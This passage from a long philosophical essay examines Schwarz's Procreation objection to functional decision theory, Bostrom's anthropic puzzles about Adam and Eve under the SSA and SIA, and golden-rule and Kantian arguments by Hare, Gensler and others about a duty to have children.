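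Perhaps the two camps use "rational" for different things. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* reports the view that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", which would make it odd to compare them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom the same post quotes, attributes much of the disagreement to semantics and to different ideas of what decision theory is for. One commenter on *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* wanted to ban the word "rational", arguing that FDT clearly wins if it makes the commenter better off and CDT only lets the commenter write in a diary about being rational. But in Schwarz's case, the FDT son is the one who is worse off and has only his claim to rationality.

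### Choosing for sons one is not

A commenter on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected to the claim that FDT beats CDT in Procreation\*, writing "you already exist!" The son knows that he exists, and at most he may be uncertain about how many branches of reality contain someone like him. The commenter argued that FDT wins only if the son ought to care about that number, and that whether he cares is arguably a matter of preference, so it is unclear what it would mean for one theory to beat the other.

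Heighn accepted that the son exists but concluded that he doesn't follow CDT, because a son who exists and decides as his father did will have children. This follows if the son's decision always matches his father's, but it is only probable if they match 99% of the time. Of the 2,000 possible sons, 1,000 exist, and 990 of those follow FDT, so a man who didn't know his own theory could be 99% sure that it was FDT. But a man who knows that he follows CDT is one of the other ten. He has learned that his father made a mistake, which he has no reason to regret.

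The beloved daughter that Yudkowsky and Soares mention is in the same position. A mother who learns which decision theory her daughter follows already knows that her daughter exists. If the daughter dreads children and faces the choice in Procreation\*, it is bad news that she follows FDT, because she will be miserable, and good news if she follows CDT instead. Yudkowsky and Soares meant their test to show that we should want the people we love to follow FDT, but here it favours CDT, even in the version that Heighn designed to be fair.

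Another commenter, under *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, generalises the point about preferences. People who argue for FDT in such cases talk as though an agent valued all copies of herself equally, while people who argue for CDT talk as though she cared only about the copy she is. The commenter therefore thinks the dispute over which theory is more rational is mostly about words. Dai called this a fair point but thought that real problems remain. Someone who cares only about the copy she is would, given the chance, change herself to stop caring in that way, and Dai thought "just use CDT" doesn't explain what to make of this.

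A further reply was that an agent's values are set by her utility function, not by FDT. In the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, an FDT agent cooperates to shorten her own sentence, however her twin fares. That is correct, but the agent who cooperates gets a shorter sentence herself if her twin cooperates too, whereas no son who exists in Procreation\* is better off for having children. If anyone benefits from FDT's recommendation there, it is the 980 extra sons who exist because their fathers followed FDT rather than CDT. Each of them would still be happier if he now did what a CDT agent does.

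Schwarz proposes giving FDT and CDT agents many different choices and seeing which agents do better, ignoring how they came to face those choices. In both Procreation and Procreation\*, this means comparing sons who already exist, and the CDT son does better by 900,000. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and that he can't prove his test is the right one. The test assumes the point at issue, since an FDT agent thinks that how he came to face a problem can matter to what he should do.

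### What makes a problem fair

A decision theory isn't expected to win in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It would do very well if a predictor rewarded its followers and punished everyone else. To exclude such cases, they informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. They say FDT seems to do better than CDT and EDT in all fair problems, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair one where it loses.

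Procreation looks fair at first. Schwarz's father does not reward or punish anyone for following a theory. He has a son because FDT recommends it to *him*, and the son's life then goes badly if the son has children and well if he doesn't, whatever his reasons. A commenter under omnizoid's last post points to an older version of the fairness test, from the paper on timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's. That version requires that results depend on the agent's choice and not on the theory that produced it, and Procreation meets this requirement among sons who exist.

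The comparison in Procreation is unfair if we include the son's birth and read "depends" as FDT does. The FDT son's birth depends on the function he is computing, but the CDT son's birth depends on FDT's output, not on anything he does. On this reading, only Procreation\* is fair, because every son's birth in it depends on the output of his own theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this repair in a footnote to their paper. They imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, may win. They think we should compare her result with Carl's result in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Carl. Heighn makes the same kind of substitution by replacing the FDT father with one who shares the son's theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no principled, general way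 to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another.

In his referee report, Schwarz questioned what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. A defender of CDT will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the result depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. By that standard Procreation\* is also unfair, because the son can't control his father. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

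The smoking lesion illustrates the evidential standard. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, omnizoid argues that EDT, not FDT, leaves people best off in this case, because its followers are less likely to smoke and people who don't smoke are healthier on average. This argument compares people who abstain with people who smoke. EDT would do worse if we gave the theories to similar groups, because converting 1,000 random people to EDT would leave just as many of them with the lesion, and they would also miss the pleasure of smoking.

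### Cases without anyone's birth

Two further cases let us test the fairness complaint without raising questions about the unborn. Schwarz linked to both in an edit to his post. A commenter proposed the first in May 2020, and Schwarz tidied it up. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back and convinces him of the following story. Before paying him, she had read the paper on FDT and worked out that, under FDT, Fred should return the $9. This amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10.

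Under FDT, Fred should return the $9. If FDT's output is "return it", he probably got $20 and ends up with $11. If it is "keep it", he probably got $10. A Fred who follows CDT keeps the $9 and has $20. The commenter argued that Alice is fair by any normal definition, because what she does doesn't depend on which theory Fred follows.

Alice plays the same part as the FDT father, and Heighn could make the same complaint about her, because she consulted FDT's output even when paying a CDT Fred. If she had instead worked out what Fred's own theory recommended, a CDT Fred would have kept $10 and an FDT Fred would still have ended up with $11. Both Freds exist whatever happens, so there is no second average on which CDT could win. This revised case therefore supports FDT more clearly than Procreation\* does. For the same reason, the original Alice case counts more clearly against FDT than Procreation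 does.

Schwarz calls his other case, Newcomb's Revenge, "even more obvious". In it, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Schwarz doesn't see why this should be less fair than Newcomb's problem, since the demon in each case favours people with a certain disposition.

In Newcomb's Revenge, however, the agent's choice has no bearing on what the demon put in the boxes, because the demon was interested in another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded a case like this in 2017, in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to people she expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They replied that any theory can be punished in one problem for what it recommends in another. Alice's case is harder for them to dismiss, because she was interested in what FDT recommends for the choice Fred is making.

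Using only problems that are fair on everybody's reading of "depends" would not show which theory is better. In such problems, the agent's choice causes everything that correlates with it, and Yudkowsky and Soares show that all three theories then recommend the same act.

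## Having children as evidence about one's place in history

The man in Procreation is certain that he was born, and the dispute is about whether he may use that fact. An older puzzle about having children, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2001, starts instead from people's knowledge of how early in history they live. In it, a couple who dread having a child discover what looks like a magical form of contraception.

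### Reasoning as a random observer

In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, but no prisoner can see the outside of his own. It seems right for each prisoner to be 90% sure that his cell is blue, and if they all bet on blue, ninety will win. They are following what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption (SSA), that one should reason as if one were chosen at random from the observers in one's *reference class*. In the simplest version, this class contains every intelligent observer who ever lives, including those not yet born.

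The self-sampling assumption (SSA) becomes controversial when we don't know how many observers there will be. Bostrom estimates that about 60 billion people lived before us. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that 200 billion humans will ever live and a 95% chance that 200 trillion will. Under SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to have your place in the order of births if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to 98%. This is the Doomsday argument, and Bostrom's puzzle applies the same reasoning to a single couple.

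### The serpent's advice

Adam and Eve are the first two humans. They know that if Eve has a child, they will lose Eden and have billions of miserable descendants. A serpent tells them to embrace and not to worry about it.

Suppose that a child would bring the total number of people to two billion. A random person would then have a one-in-a-billion chance of being among the first two. If there is no child, Adam and Eve are the only people, so that chance is 1. Suppose also that, going by biology alone, an embrace is as likely as not to lead to a child. Then, if they embrace:

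P(child | among the first two) = (1/2 × 10⁻⁹) / (1/2 × 10⁻⁹ + 1/2 × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁹

They can therefore be almost sure that they will not have a child. Bostrom adds that Eve would have to accept this even if she knew everything about human reproduction.

In a second case, Lazy Adam, the couple have a foolproof way of producing a child, and Adam is tired of hunting. They firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of this is only one in 10,000, but that is 100,000 times greater than one in a billion. Adam can therefore rest, about 99.999% sure that a deer is on its way.

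The method also seems to work on the past. Adam shuffles a pack of cards, and later Eve, who hasn't touched it, names the queen of spades. They resolve to have a child unless that card is already on top, and can then be virtually certain that it is.

However, with two billion descendants, the method works for only two mornings. The chance of a deer on both mornings would ordinarily be one in 100 million, but Adam can be about 91% sure of getting both. For three mornings the chance is one in a trillion, which is lower than the chance of being among the first two of two billion people, so he should expect the plan to fail. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom calculates that ten mornings would require around 10⁴⁰ descendants.

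### Can Adam summon deer?

Bostrom says that Adam's resolution is a sign that a deer will come, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but doesn't cause the deer to come. Someone outside Adam's reference class who knew all the same facts about the world would still put the chance of a deer at one in 10,000. Adam disagrees only because he also knows that he is one of the first two people.

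Bostrom also argues that if Adam had tried the method, almost certainly no deer would have come, even though it would have been rational for him to expect one. To test this, we imagine a world with the same laws of nature as ours and the same history up to Adam's resolution. The deer in that world are wherever they were anyway, and nothing in the laws draws them to his cave.

Adam can't use this argument to correct his mistake, because it relies on the fact that many people came after him, which we know and he doesn't. If he knew we would exist, he could be certain the method would fail, since we can exist only if he has a child.

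One might object that a principle is bad if it misleads people in this way. Bostrom answers that ten of the prisoners in the dungeon are misled too, and that the first two humans are in a very unusual position. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, replies that the problem is that Adam shouldn't be confident of a deer in the first place, not that he would turn out to be wrong. Similarly, a theory on which people who feel lucky should be 90% sure of getting heads would be bad even if some of them did get heads.

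The dungeon also supports SSA because we can count how many prisoners win their bets, but a similar count is evidence against SSA in Adam's case. If 10,000 Adams in 10,000 Edens made the resolution, about one would get his deer. A defender of SSA can answer that if all these Edens were real, the Adams would belong to one reference class. The total number of people would then hardly depend on what happened in any one Eden, and under SSA each Adam should expect a deer with a probability of one in 10,000. This saves SSA from contradiction, but it is strange that Adam's confidence should depend on there being no other Edens anywhere.

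Adelstein also discusses a reply by Milan Ćirković, who suggests that such situations are very unlikely to arise. Suppose the couple were as likely as not to make the resolution, and would have had no child without it. Under SSA, the odds are then about 10,000 to 1 that they won't make it. Adelstein finds this just as odd. An act's consequences normally affect whether we expect someone to do it only because he considers them, but here they would count as evidence even if he never thought about them.

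### Who belongs in the reference class

Bostrom himself calls the advice to Adam and Eve "deeply counterintuitive". In the book's next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, he proposes to avoid this conclusion by applying self-sampling to brief stretches of a person's life, which he calls observer-moments, and letting different moments have different reference classes.

His example is a machine that tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates a man with a black beard and a man with a white one, and on tails only a man with a black beard. Each man spends an hour in the dark, then an hour in the light with a mirror. One man sees that his beard is black. If we count each hour as one moment and put every moment in the same class, then one moment in four is like his if the coin landed heads, and one in two if it landed tails, so his probability for heads falls to 1/3. But if his class contains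 only moments of seeing a black beard, then every moment in it is like his however the coin landed, and his probability for heads stays at 1/2.

Adam can use the same solution. If his reference class leaves out everyone who knows they were born later, its members should not be surprised to be among the first two people, and he has no reason to expect a deer.

The class can't be too narrow, though. In a large enough universe, someone somewhere observes almost anything, including false readings of every physical constant. If the class contained only moments that feel exactly like one's own, theories of such a universe would all predict equally well that some moment like ours exists, and our observations could not count against any of them. Bostrom therefore wants a class of intermediate width, but he gives no general rule for choosing one. He does not say that the widest class is irrational,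 so anyone who is comfortable with Adam's conclusion may keep that class.

Adelstein objects that a narrower class only hides the problem, using a case in which Adam doesn't yet know who he is. Adam thinks the first human is equally likely to have no descendants or enough to bring the total number of people to 10 billion. He accepts that if there are 10 billion people, he is probably not the first. Then he learns that he is the first. This was certain if the first human has no descendants and very unlikely if there are 10 billion people, so he should now favor the hypothesis that the first human has no descendants.

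If he stays at 50%, he breaks a basic rule of probability. Learning that he came later would have made him certain that there were many people. Learning that he came first must therefore make him less confident that there were many. Otherwise, he could predict that finding out his rank would, on average, raise his confidence.

In Bostrom's example with the beards, the answer to this sort of argument is that a man who turns on the light also loses some knowledge. He can no longer truly think "I am now in the dark", so he needn't simply update the probabilities he had an hour ago. This is true but doesn't seem like enough, because anyone who learns something stops being a person who doesn't know it, and we don't usually treat that as a reason to ignore what they have learned.

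### The self-indication assumption and its price

Another solution leaves the reference class alone and adds the self-indication assumption (SIA), in a version that counts all observers and not just those who share one's evidence. If one hypothesis implies a billion times as many people as another, your existence then makes it a billion times more likely relative to the other. For Adam, this exactly cancels the effect of learning that he came first:

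| | No child | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Relative probability from biology | 1 | 1 |
| Number of people (SIA) | 2 | 2,000,000,000 |
| Chance of being among the first two (SSA) | 1 | 1/1,000,000,000 |
| Product | 2 | 2 |

The two hypotheses are equally likely again, so an embrace carries a 50% risk of a child. The chance of a deer returns to one in 10,000, and the chance of the queen of spades to one in 52. Counting only people who share one's evidence gives the same probabilities in one step, because there is exactly one first couple whether or not Eve has a child.

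Bostrom thinks the self-indication assumption (SIA) has consequences too implausible to accept. In his best-known objection, physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates, one that implies a trillion trillion observers and one that implies a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because by SIA the second theory is about a trillion times more likely.

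Adelstein accepts this consequence. He points out that SIA can make us confident about past events that led to more people, but not about future ones. A deer that has yet to appear can't explain anything Adam has already observed. But suppose that a poker game a century ago settled whether our universe would be finite or infinite, and that it would be infinite only if the players drew a long run of royal flushes. Under SIA, we should be confident that they drew them. Adelstein compares this to inferring from present evidence that Caesar crossed the Rubicon.

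Adelstein also argues that SSA is just as presumptuous. If archaeologists found strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us, a follower of SSA would have to tell them they were probably wrong, because so many earlier people would make us surprisingly late. That seems a fair reply to anyone who rejects SIA in favor of SSA with a wide reference class. But he accepts that SIA supports the existence of every possible person, which is a lot to infer from one's own existence.

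Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, starts instead from the principle that if we know the objective chance of something, our confidence in it should normally match that chance. Bostrom also considers this principle, but thinks people in Adam's position are an exception because they have extra information about their place in history. Thomas formulates the principle for people who know who and when they are, and concludes that the end of humanity isn't especially near. Adam knows that he is the first man and that the chance of a deer is one in 10,000, so by the same principle his confidence should also be one in 10,000. This solution is more modest than SIA, but it concerns known chances, so the physicists can't use it alone to compare two theories when nobody knows of any chance that either is true.

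### Why this is not Procreation

Adam exists whatever he decides. His decision affects how many other people will exist, and therefore whether he is one of two people or one of two billion. In Schwarz's case, the son's decision is supposed to bear on whether he himself exists, and the number of other people doesn't matter.

Adam reaches his strange conclusion by using his early birth as evidence, whereas the son reaches his by following a rule that bars him from using the fact that he was born. One can therefore consistently reject both conclusions by holding that the son may rely on his existence and that Adam's early birth is not evidence about deer. Choosing between SSA and SIA wouldn't help the son, because he is already certain that he exists and that his father had a child.

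Eve's card trick resembles Procreation more than the deer case does, in that the card, like the father's decision, is already settled when she chooses. But the father may have reasoned as his son does, and no reasoning like Eve's determined the card. FDT therefore gives her no reason to think that the card depends on her choice.

### What Adam should do

Suppose that Adam is selfish, that an embrace or a deer is worth 1 to him and that a child would cost him 4. The decision theories then give this advice:

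| | Embrace? | Resolve to have a child unless a deer comes? |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with SSA | yes | yes |
| EDT with SIA | no | no |
| CDT with SSA | depends on what he expects to do | no |
| CDT with SIA | no | no |
| Updateless rule | no | no |

Under EDT with SSA, an embrace carries almost no risk of conceiving a child, and making the resolution is strong evidence that Adam will get a deer. He should therefore make the resolution unless having a child would be about 100,000 times as bad for him as getting a deer would be good. Under SIA, the risk from an embrace is one half, which gives an expected loss of 2 for a benefit of 1.

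CDT never recommends the resolution, however confident Adam is that a deer is coming. If a deer is coming, he will get it without the resolution, and if none is coming, the resolution leaves him with a child. Bostrom discusses a larger version, in which a world government called UN++ tries to prevent gamma-ray bursts by resolving to create vast numbers of people if the bursts happen. He says CDT would reject the plan if the resulting coincidences didn't count as causation. He also says non-causal theories would recommend it if the bursts were bad enough, but he wrote before anyone had proposed an updateless rule, which is non-causal and would reject the plan.

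The embrace is more difficult for CDT, because it really can cause a child. Suppose that the state of Eve's body that morning already determines whether it would. If the couple abstain, Adam has no reason to think this any more or less likely than one half. If they embrace, then under SSA it almost certainly wouldn't. So if e is his confidence that they will embrace, his probability that an embrace would lead to a child is about

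(1 − e) / 2

If Adam is sure that they will abstain, this probability is one half, the expected loss is 2, and they should abstain. If he is 90% sure that they will embrace, the probability is 5%, the expected loss is only 0.2, and they should embrace. The advice changes when he thinks they are equally likely to embrace or abstain, so Adam should do whichever he already thinks more likely. Bostrom finds a similar circularity in UN++, where the government should choose whatever it first guesses it will choose if a long enough run of coincidences would count as causation.

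An updateless rule uses the probabilities from before Adam considers his birth rank, one half for a child and one in 10,000 for a deer, so he should abstain and go hunting. FDT gives the same advice, because neither the deer nor Eve's body computes his decision function. This kind of rule therefore gives Adam ordinary advice, although it recommends unwanted children to the son.

This changes if Adam cares about average welfare instead of his own. As Armstrong shows, people who want to raise the average can act as though they accepted SSA. If the couple embrace and have no child, the average rises by 1. If they have a child, their loss is spread over two billion people and barely lowers the average. The expected gain is about one half, so they should embrace even though they think a child is as likely as not. But this assumes that their descendants would be as happy as they are in Eden. In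 Bostrom's story the descendants are miserable, which would give an Adam who cared about the average more reason to abstain.

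## Moral arguments from being glad to have been born

Adam and the man in Procreation both decide whether to have a child by asking what it would mean for themselves. Moral philosophers have also argued from the fact that we were born, but their conclusions are about what we owe to the children we might have. In *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, R. M. Hare (1975) gives an argument about abortion that doesn't depend on whether a fetus is a person or has rights. The argument also applies to couples deciding whether to conceive.

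### Doing what we are glad others did

Hare begins with the golden rule, which tells us to treat other people as we want them to treat us. He changes it in two ways. First he moves it into the past, so that we should do to others as we wish they had done to us. Then he replaces the wish with something that really happened, so that we should do to others what we are glad they did to us. He thinks a change of tense can't matter morally, and that the second change keeps the spirit of the rule. The rest of the argument is short:

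1. We should do to others what we are glad that others did to us.
2. We are glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that led to our birth.
3. Therefore, other things being equal, we should not end a pregnancy that would lead to the birth of someone with a life like ours.

A life is "like ours" if it has the things that make us glad to have been born. Someone who isn't glad to have been born still has to follow the rule because, according to Hare, even she wishes that, if she had been going to be glad to be alive, nobody would have aborted her. The rule therefore covers every fetus that would grow into someone glad to be alive.

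Hare is also glad that his parents had sex and didn't use contraception. By the same rule, he has a duty "not to abstain from procreation". One might object that a fetus already exists in one place, while an egg and a sperm are still apart. Hare answers that if he had a duty to open a door that needed two keys, it wouldn't matter that one was in the lock and the other in his trousers.

He does think abortion is usually harder to justify than contraception. A fetus is much more likely to become an adult than a single act of sex is to produce one. An abortion also delays the next child by months, whereas a couple who don't conceive now may do so five minutes later. And parents grow attached to a child in the womb. But these are differences of degree, so they don't remove the duty to have children.

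### How many children the rule demands

The rule seems to require everyone to have as many children as possible, and Hare asks whether this includes even monks and nuns. He answers that the rule covers everyone a choice affects, and we often can't do for all of them what we are glad others did for us. When we can't, he says, we should imagine living all their lives in turn, in random order, and do what we would want done.

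Suppose that a pregnant woman will have at most one more child. Hare puts the chance that a normal pregnancy leads to a living child at about 80%. Suppose also that if she ends this pregnancy, she has a 40% chance of having a child later, and that a happy life is worth 100. Leaving out her own interests, the two choices are worth:

Continue: 0.8 × 100 = 80

End: 0.4 × 100 = 40

Someone who had to live both possible children's lives would want her to continue the pregnancy. But if she has had rubella and this child's life would be worth only 30, continuing is worth 24 and she should end the pregnancy. Her own life counts too, so if having the child would make her miserable, she should continue only if the child would gain more than she would lose.

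The same reasoning limits how many people we should create. Hare imagines that we could create adults by waving a wand. At some point, each new person would burden the others by more than he gained, and we should stop. Hare (1990), in *Un enfoque kantiano sobre el aborto*, the Spanish version of a paper from the previous year, adds that if we created everyone we could, most of them might wish we hadn't. The argument would then fail, because it assumes that people are glad to have been born.

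Once there is a limit, Hare sees no general reason to favor one possible person over another, since each would have as much reason to be glad. This could weaken the duty of any particular couple. If their staying childless leads another couple to have an additional child, the total is the same; otherwise, there is one fewer glad person. In 1975 Hare said he was baffled by the question of how far one birth replaces another, but the strength of a couple's duty under his rule depends on the answer.

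### Being glad of what nobody owed us

A woman whose life was saved by a stranger's kidney is very glad the stranger donated it. It doesn't seem to follow that she must donate a kidney to a stranger herself. We are often glad of what people did for us out of generosity. Hare's change from what we *wish* others would do to what we are *glad* they did makes it easy to treat such generosity as a duty.

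Hare could accept that she ought to give the kidney if living both lives in turn would make her want the donation to happen. But then the argument rests on adding up everyone's gains and losses, and her gladness only helps her notice how large one of the gains is. Someone who doubts that possible people should be counted won't change her mind on learning that she is glad to be alive.

Hare raises a form of this objection in his later paper. He imagines going back in time to advise his mother as she decides whether to abort him. He wouldn't tell her to have the abortion, since he values his life for the good things in it. But he might tell her that an abortion wouldn't be wrong and ask her, please, not to have one. He calls this possibility important but too difficult to discuss in that paper. He says that if he has to give her positive moral advice, he can only say "you ought to" or "you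 ought not to", and he chooses the second. This leaves out "you may", which is also moral advice and is what the objector would tell her.

Some critics address a related argument by the philosopher Harry Gensler, which appeals to consent instead of gladness. Gensler argues that if I think it is all right to do something to others, I must, to be consistent, consent to the idea of someone doing it to me. He concludes that few people can consistently think abortion normally permissible, because few consent to the idea of their mothers having aborted them. Wilson (1988), in *On a Kantian Argument Against Abortion*, replies that we can disapprove of an act being done to us without thinking it immoral. For example, he wouldn't consent to someone putting sugar in his coffee, because he doesn't like sweet coffee, but he sees nothing wrong with doing it.

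Wilson also argues that nobody can consent to the past. If a woman is about to take $10 from my pocket, I can agree or refuse, but once she has taken it there is nothing left for me to consent to. Hare's original argument avoids this problem because people can be glad about things that happened long ago. But gladness is less closely tied than consent to a judgment about right and wrong, since I can be glad of an accident.

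Pogge (2012), answering a question from a member of the public about Kant and abortion, argues that although most people are happy to be alive, it doesn't follow that a rational being *must* will its own existence. Some philosophers think that parents violate their children's rights by having them. Pogge's point is a good answer to anyone who claims that consistency alone rules out abortion or childlessness. It matters less to Hare, whose argument relies only on the fact that most people are glad to have been born.

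### Whom the childless would wrong

Hare objects to the claim that a couple who decide against having a child have treated nobody badly, because it would mean that preventing someone's existence could never wrong that person, simply because it succeeded. He also points out that people thank God for creating them, and that Aristotle thought we owe our fathers gratitude for causing us to exist. Hare thinks that if it makes sense to say our fathers did well by us, it also makes sense to say they would have done less well by us if they had not had us.

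Hare then separates two things the objector might mean. The first is that we can't identify a merely possible person. But we can refer to the child a couple would have had if they had started five minutes ago, even though that child will never exist. The second is that a merely possible person isn't real. Hare answers by imagining a generation that releases radioactive material and so makes its successors' lives worse. If the damage halved the size of the next generation, he says, we would think the earlier generation had treated the next one badly. It would be strange if making everyone sterile did the next generation no wrong.

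The example is weaker than it looks. Those born into the smaller generation may have real complaints about the world they inherit, and people living when everyone became sterile would lose the chance to have children. We can condemn the release for these reasons without supposing that it harmed anyone who was never born. Broome disagrees with Greaves and Cusbert about whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Hare tries to cast doubt on Broome's view but calls the matter very perplexing.

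Hare's later conversation with his mother is meant to avoid the problem. The Hare who gives the advice is a real person with a real preference, so no merely possible people are involved. He judges that his mother ought not to abort him, so he must judge the same way in any case with all the same non-moral details, including hypothetical ones. Lara Denis (2007), in *Abortion and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, calls the device a "time-switch into the past".

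But possible people become relevant again when Hare applies the judgment to someone else. His mother's decision led to a man who could look back on it and be glad. If a couple now decide against having a child, no one will look back on their decision in that way. A critic can say that this non-moral difference between the cases matters. Hare can reply that the couple's own choice creates the difference, so they can't use it to justify that choice. Each answer is reasonable only if one already has a view about whether possible people count.

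Later in the same paper, Hare does appeal to the interests of potential people, saying that the person a fetus would become has a very large interest in being born. Giubilini (2012), in *Abortion and the Argument from Potential*, takes Hare's argument to rest on these interests and denies that it is a valid objection to abortion. David Boonin (1997), in *Against the Golden Rule Argument Against Abortion*, also rejects this kind of argument. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Boonin's later book *A Defense of Abortion* ties the right to life to organized cortical brain activity, because a fetus can't have any actual desires before that activity begins, around the 25th week. By that standard, the fact that an embryo would one day be glad to be alive doesn't give it a right to life, and a child nobody has conceived has no such right either. Hare could agree, since he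 deliberately avoids talking about rights, but he would still have to explain why a future desire gives us a duty now.

### Trying to stop at abortion

Gensler thinks abortion is normally wrong but contraception isn't. Wilson objects that Gensler's argument would make contraception and abstinence wrong too, since we also don't consent to the idea of our parents having prevented our conception.

Gensler anticipated this. He says he can will that nobody ever has an abortion, but he can't will that nobody ever prevents conception, because the world would fill with starving people. So, with some hesitation, he accepts that his parents might have conceived someone else in September 1944 instead of him in August. To be consistent, he gives up the claim to exist that the man in Procreation protects by having children.

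Wilson answers that this argument rests on consequences, not consistency. Moreover, the starving world would come from everyone having as many children as possible, which most couples wouldn't do even without contraception. He also imagines a world without contraception, where every sexual act produces a child and people die if they don't have sex. Banning abortion there would cause the same overcrowding that Gensler fears from banning contraception.

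Hare has less trouble with the objection because he accepts most of it. In his later paper, he grants that any reason his argument gives against abortion applies equally to contraception and abstinence, and he expects any further reasons against abortion to be fairly weak. He counts overcrowding among the harms that can outweigh the duty to have children. His position is more consistent than Gensler's, but someone who finds it absurd that a childless couple need an excuse can reject Hare's rule because it implies this duty.

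### What if nobody had children?

A more familiar argument appeals to what would happen if everyone stayed childless, without relying on gladness. It resembles Immanuel Kant's test, under which we may act on a maxim (the principle behind our action) only if we can will that everyone follow it. In *Euthanasia* (1975), Hare remarks that Kant's test and the golden rule both base moral judgments on what we can will.

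If everyone adopted the maxim "I will have no children", the last people would grow old with nobody to look after them, and then humanity would end. We can imagine such a world without logical contradiction, but supposedly we can't *will* it. According to Pogge, Kant thought that rational beings necessarily will that rational life continue. Tóth (2020), in a Hungarian text for university students, calls deliberate childlessness absolutely immoral because humanity would die out within 100 years if everyone chose it.

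Not everyone agrees that this would be wrong. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines everyone choosing to give up the ability to have children in order to live for a thousand years. He says some pessimists would see nothing wrong in this, since they think it wrong to inflict life's suffering on anyone new. They could therefore will universal childlessness. Pogge also asks whether Kant's premise would still protect humanity if similar species lived on other planets, because rational life would then continue without us.

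Even people who would hate to see humanity end don't usually think that a childless person is helping to end it. If having no children were wrong because humanity would end if everyone did the same, becoming a dentist would also be wrong, since we would all starve if everyone were a dentist and nobody farmed.

Pogge (2011) had earlier avoided this result by changing what we universalize. Following T. M. Scanlon, he asks whether we can will that everyone be *permitted* to stay childless. We can, because enough people would have children anyway. The permission might fail the test if so few people wanted children that humanity would die out, but that is not our situation.

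One can also keep Kant's test and describe the maxim more exactly. The man who dreads children may be acting on the principle "I will stay childless if children would make me miserable and enough other people want them". Suppose one woman in ten also stays childless on this principle. If the population needs an average of about 2.1 children per woman to remain steady, the other women would need about 2.3 each. Everyone can follow the maxim without threatening humanity's future.

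But if we can add any details we like, almost every maxim will pass Kant's test. A thief could adopt the maxim of stealing only on his fortieth birthday from a shop with a green door. According to Korsgaard, in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, the test is whether the reasons in a maxim are sufficient for the act. The green door is no part of the thief's reason for stealing, so he can't use it to pass. Likewise, if the man who dreads children would still refuse to have them when humanity's survival depended on him, then "enough other people want them" isn't really part of his maxim.

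Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, would drop such policies from the test. Someone whose policy is to do whatever is best for himself does nothing wrong when he pays his debts, though the policy would lead him to do wrong at other times. Similarly, a man with a policy of never having children might be wrong to follow it if he were one of the last people alive, but that doesn't make it wrong for him to follow it today.

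Showing that a maxim of staying childless fails Kant's universalization tests would not establish a duty to have children. *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test to Derive Obligations* argues that these tests can't produce obligations on their own. A man who may not stay childless when acting on one maxim might still be permitted to do so when acting on another.

### Rules that cover one's parents

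The man in Procreation is glad that his father put up with a miserable life to have him. By Hare's rule, this gives him some reason to do the same for a child of his own. As in FDT, he judges his choice by a rule that also covers his father's. But Hare never suggests that refusing would put the man's own birth at risk. Hare's rule would apply even if his father had had him by accident. Kant's test doesn't involve the man's birth either. He imagines everyone following his maxim, but the test doesn't treat anyone else's choice as depending on his.

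These differences lead to different advice. Suppose that a selfish man dreads children, and that his father's choice depends strongly on his own unless the table says otherwise:

| Situation | Does Hare's rule give him a reason to have a child? | Does FDT? |
|---|---|---|
| He is glad to exist, and his child would be too | yes | yes |
| The same, but his father never followed FDT | yes | no |
| He is glad to exist, but his child would wish never to have been born | no | yes |
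| He wishes he had never been born, but his child would be glad to exist | yes | no |

The man's misery can still outweigh Hare's reason for having a child. On Heighn's values, and assuming that we can compare the two lives, having a child makes the man's life worth 900,000 less. A child who stayed childless would have a life worth 1,000,000, so Hare's rule narrowly favors having him. If the child also had a child, his life would be worth only 100,000, and the rule would favor not having him unless the lives of later descendants made up the difference. Under FDT, the child's life matters only if the man cares about it.

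Some of Procreation's appeal may come from Hare's argument. It can seem ungenerous of a man to be glad that his father accepted misery for his sake and then refuse to accept it for anyone else, much as it seems ungrateful of a hitchhiker not to pay the driver who saved her. But if the man knows that his child would have a wretched life, having the child is not generous. His only remaining reason would be to protect his own birth, and few people would think that a good enough reason to create someone who will wish never to have been born.
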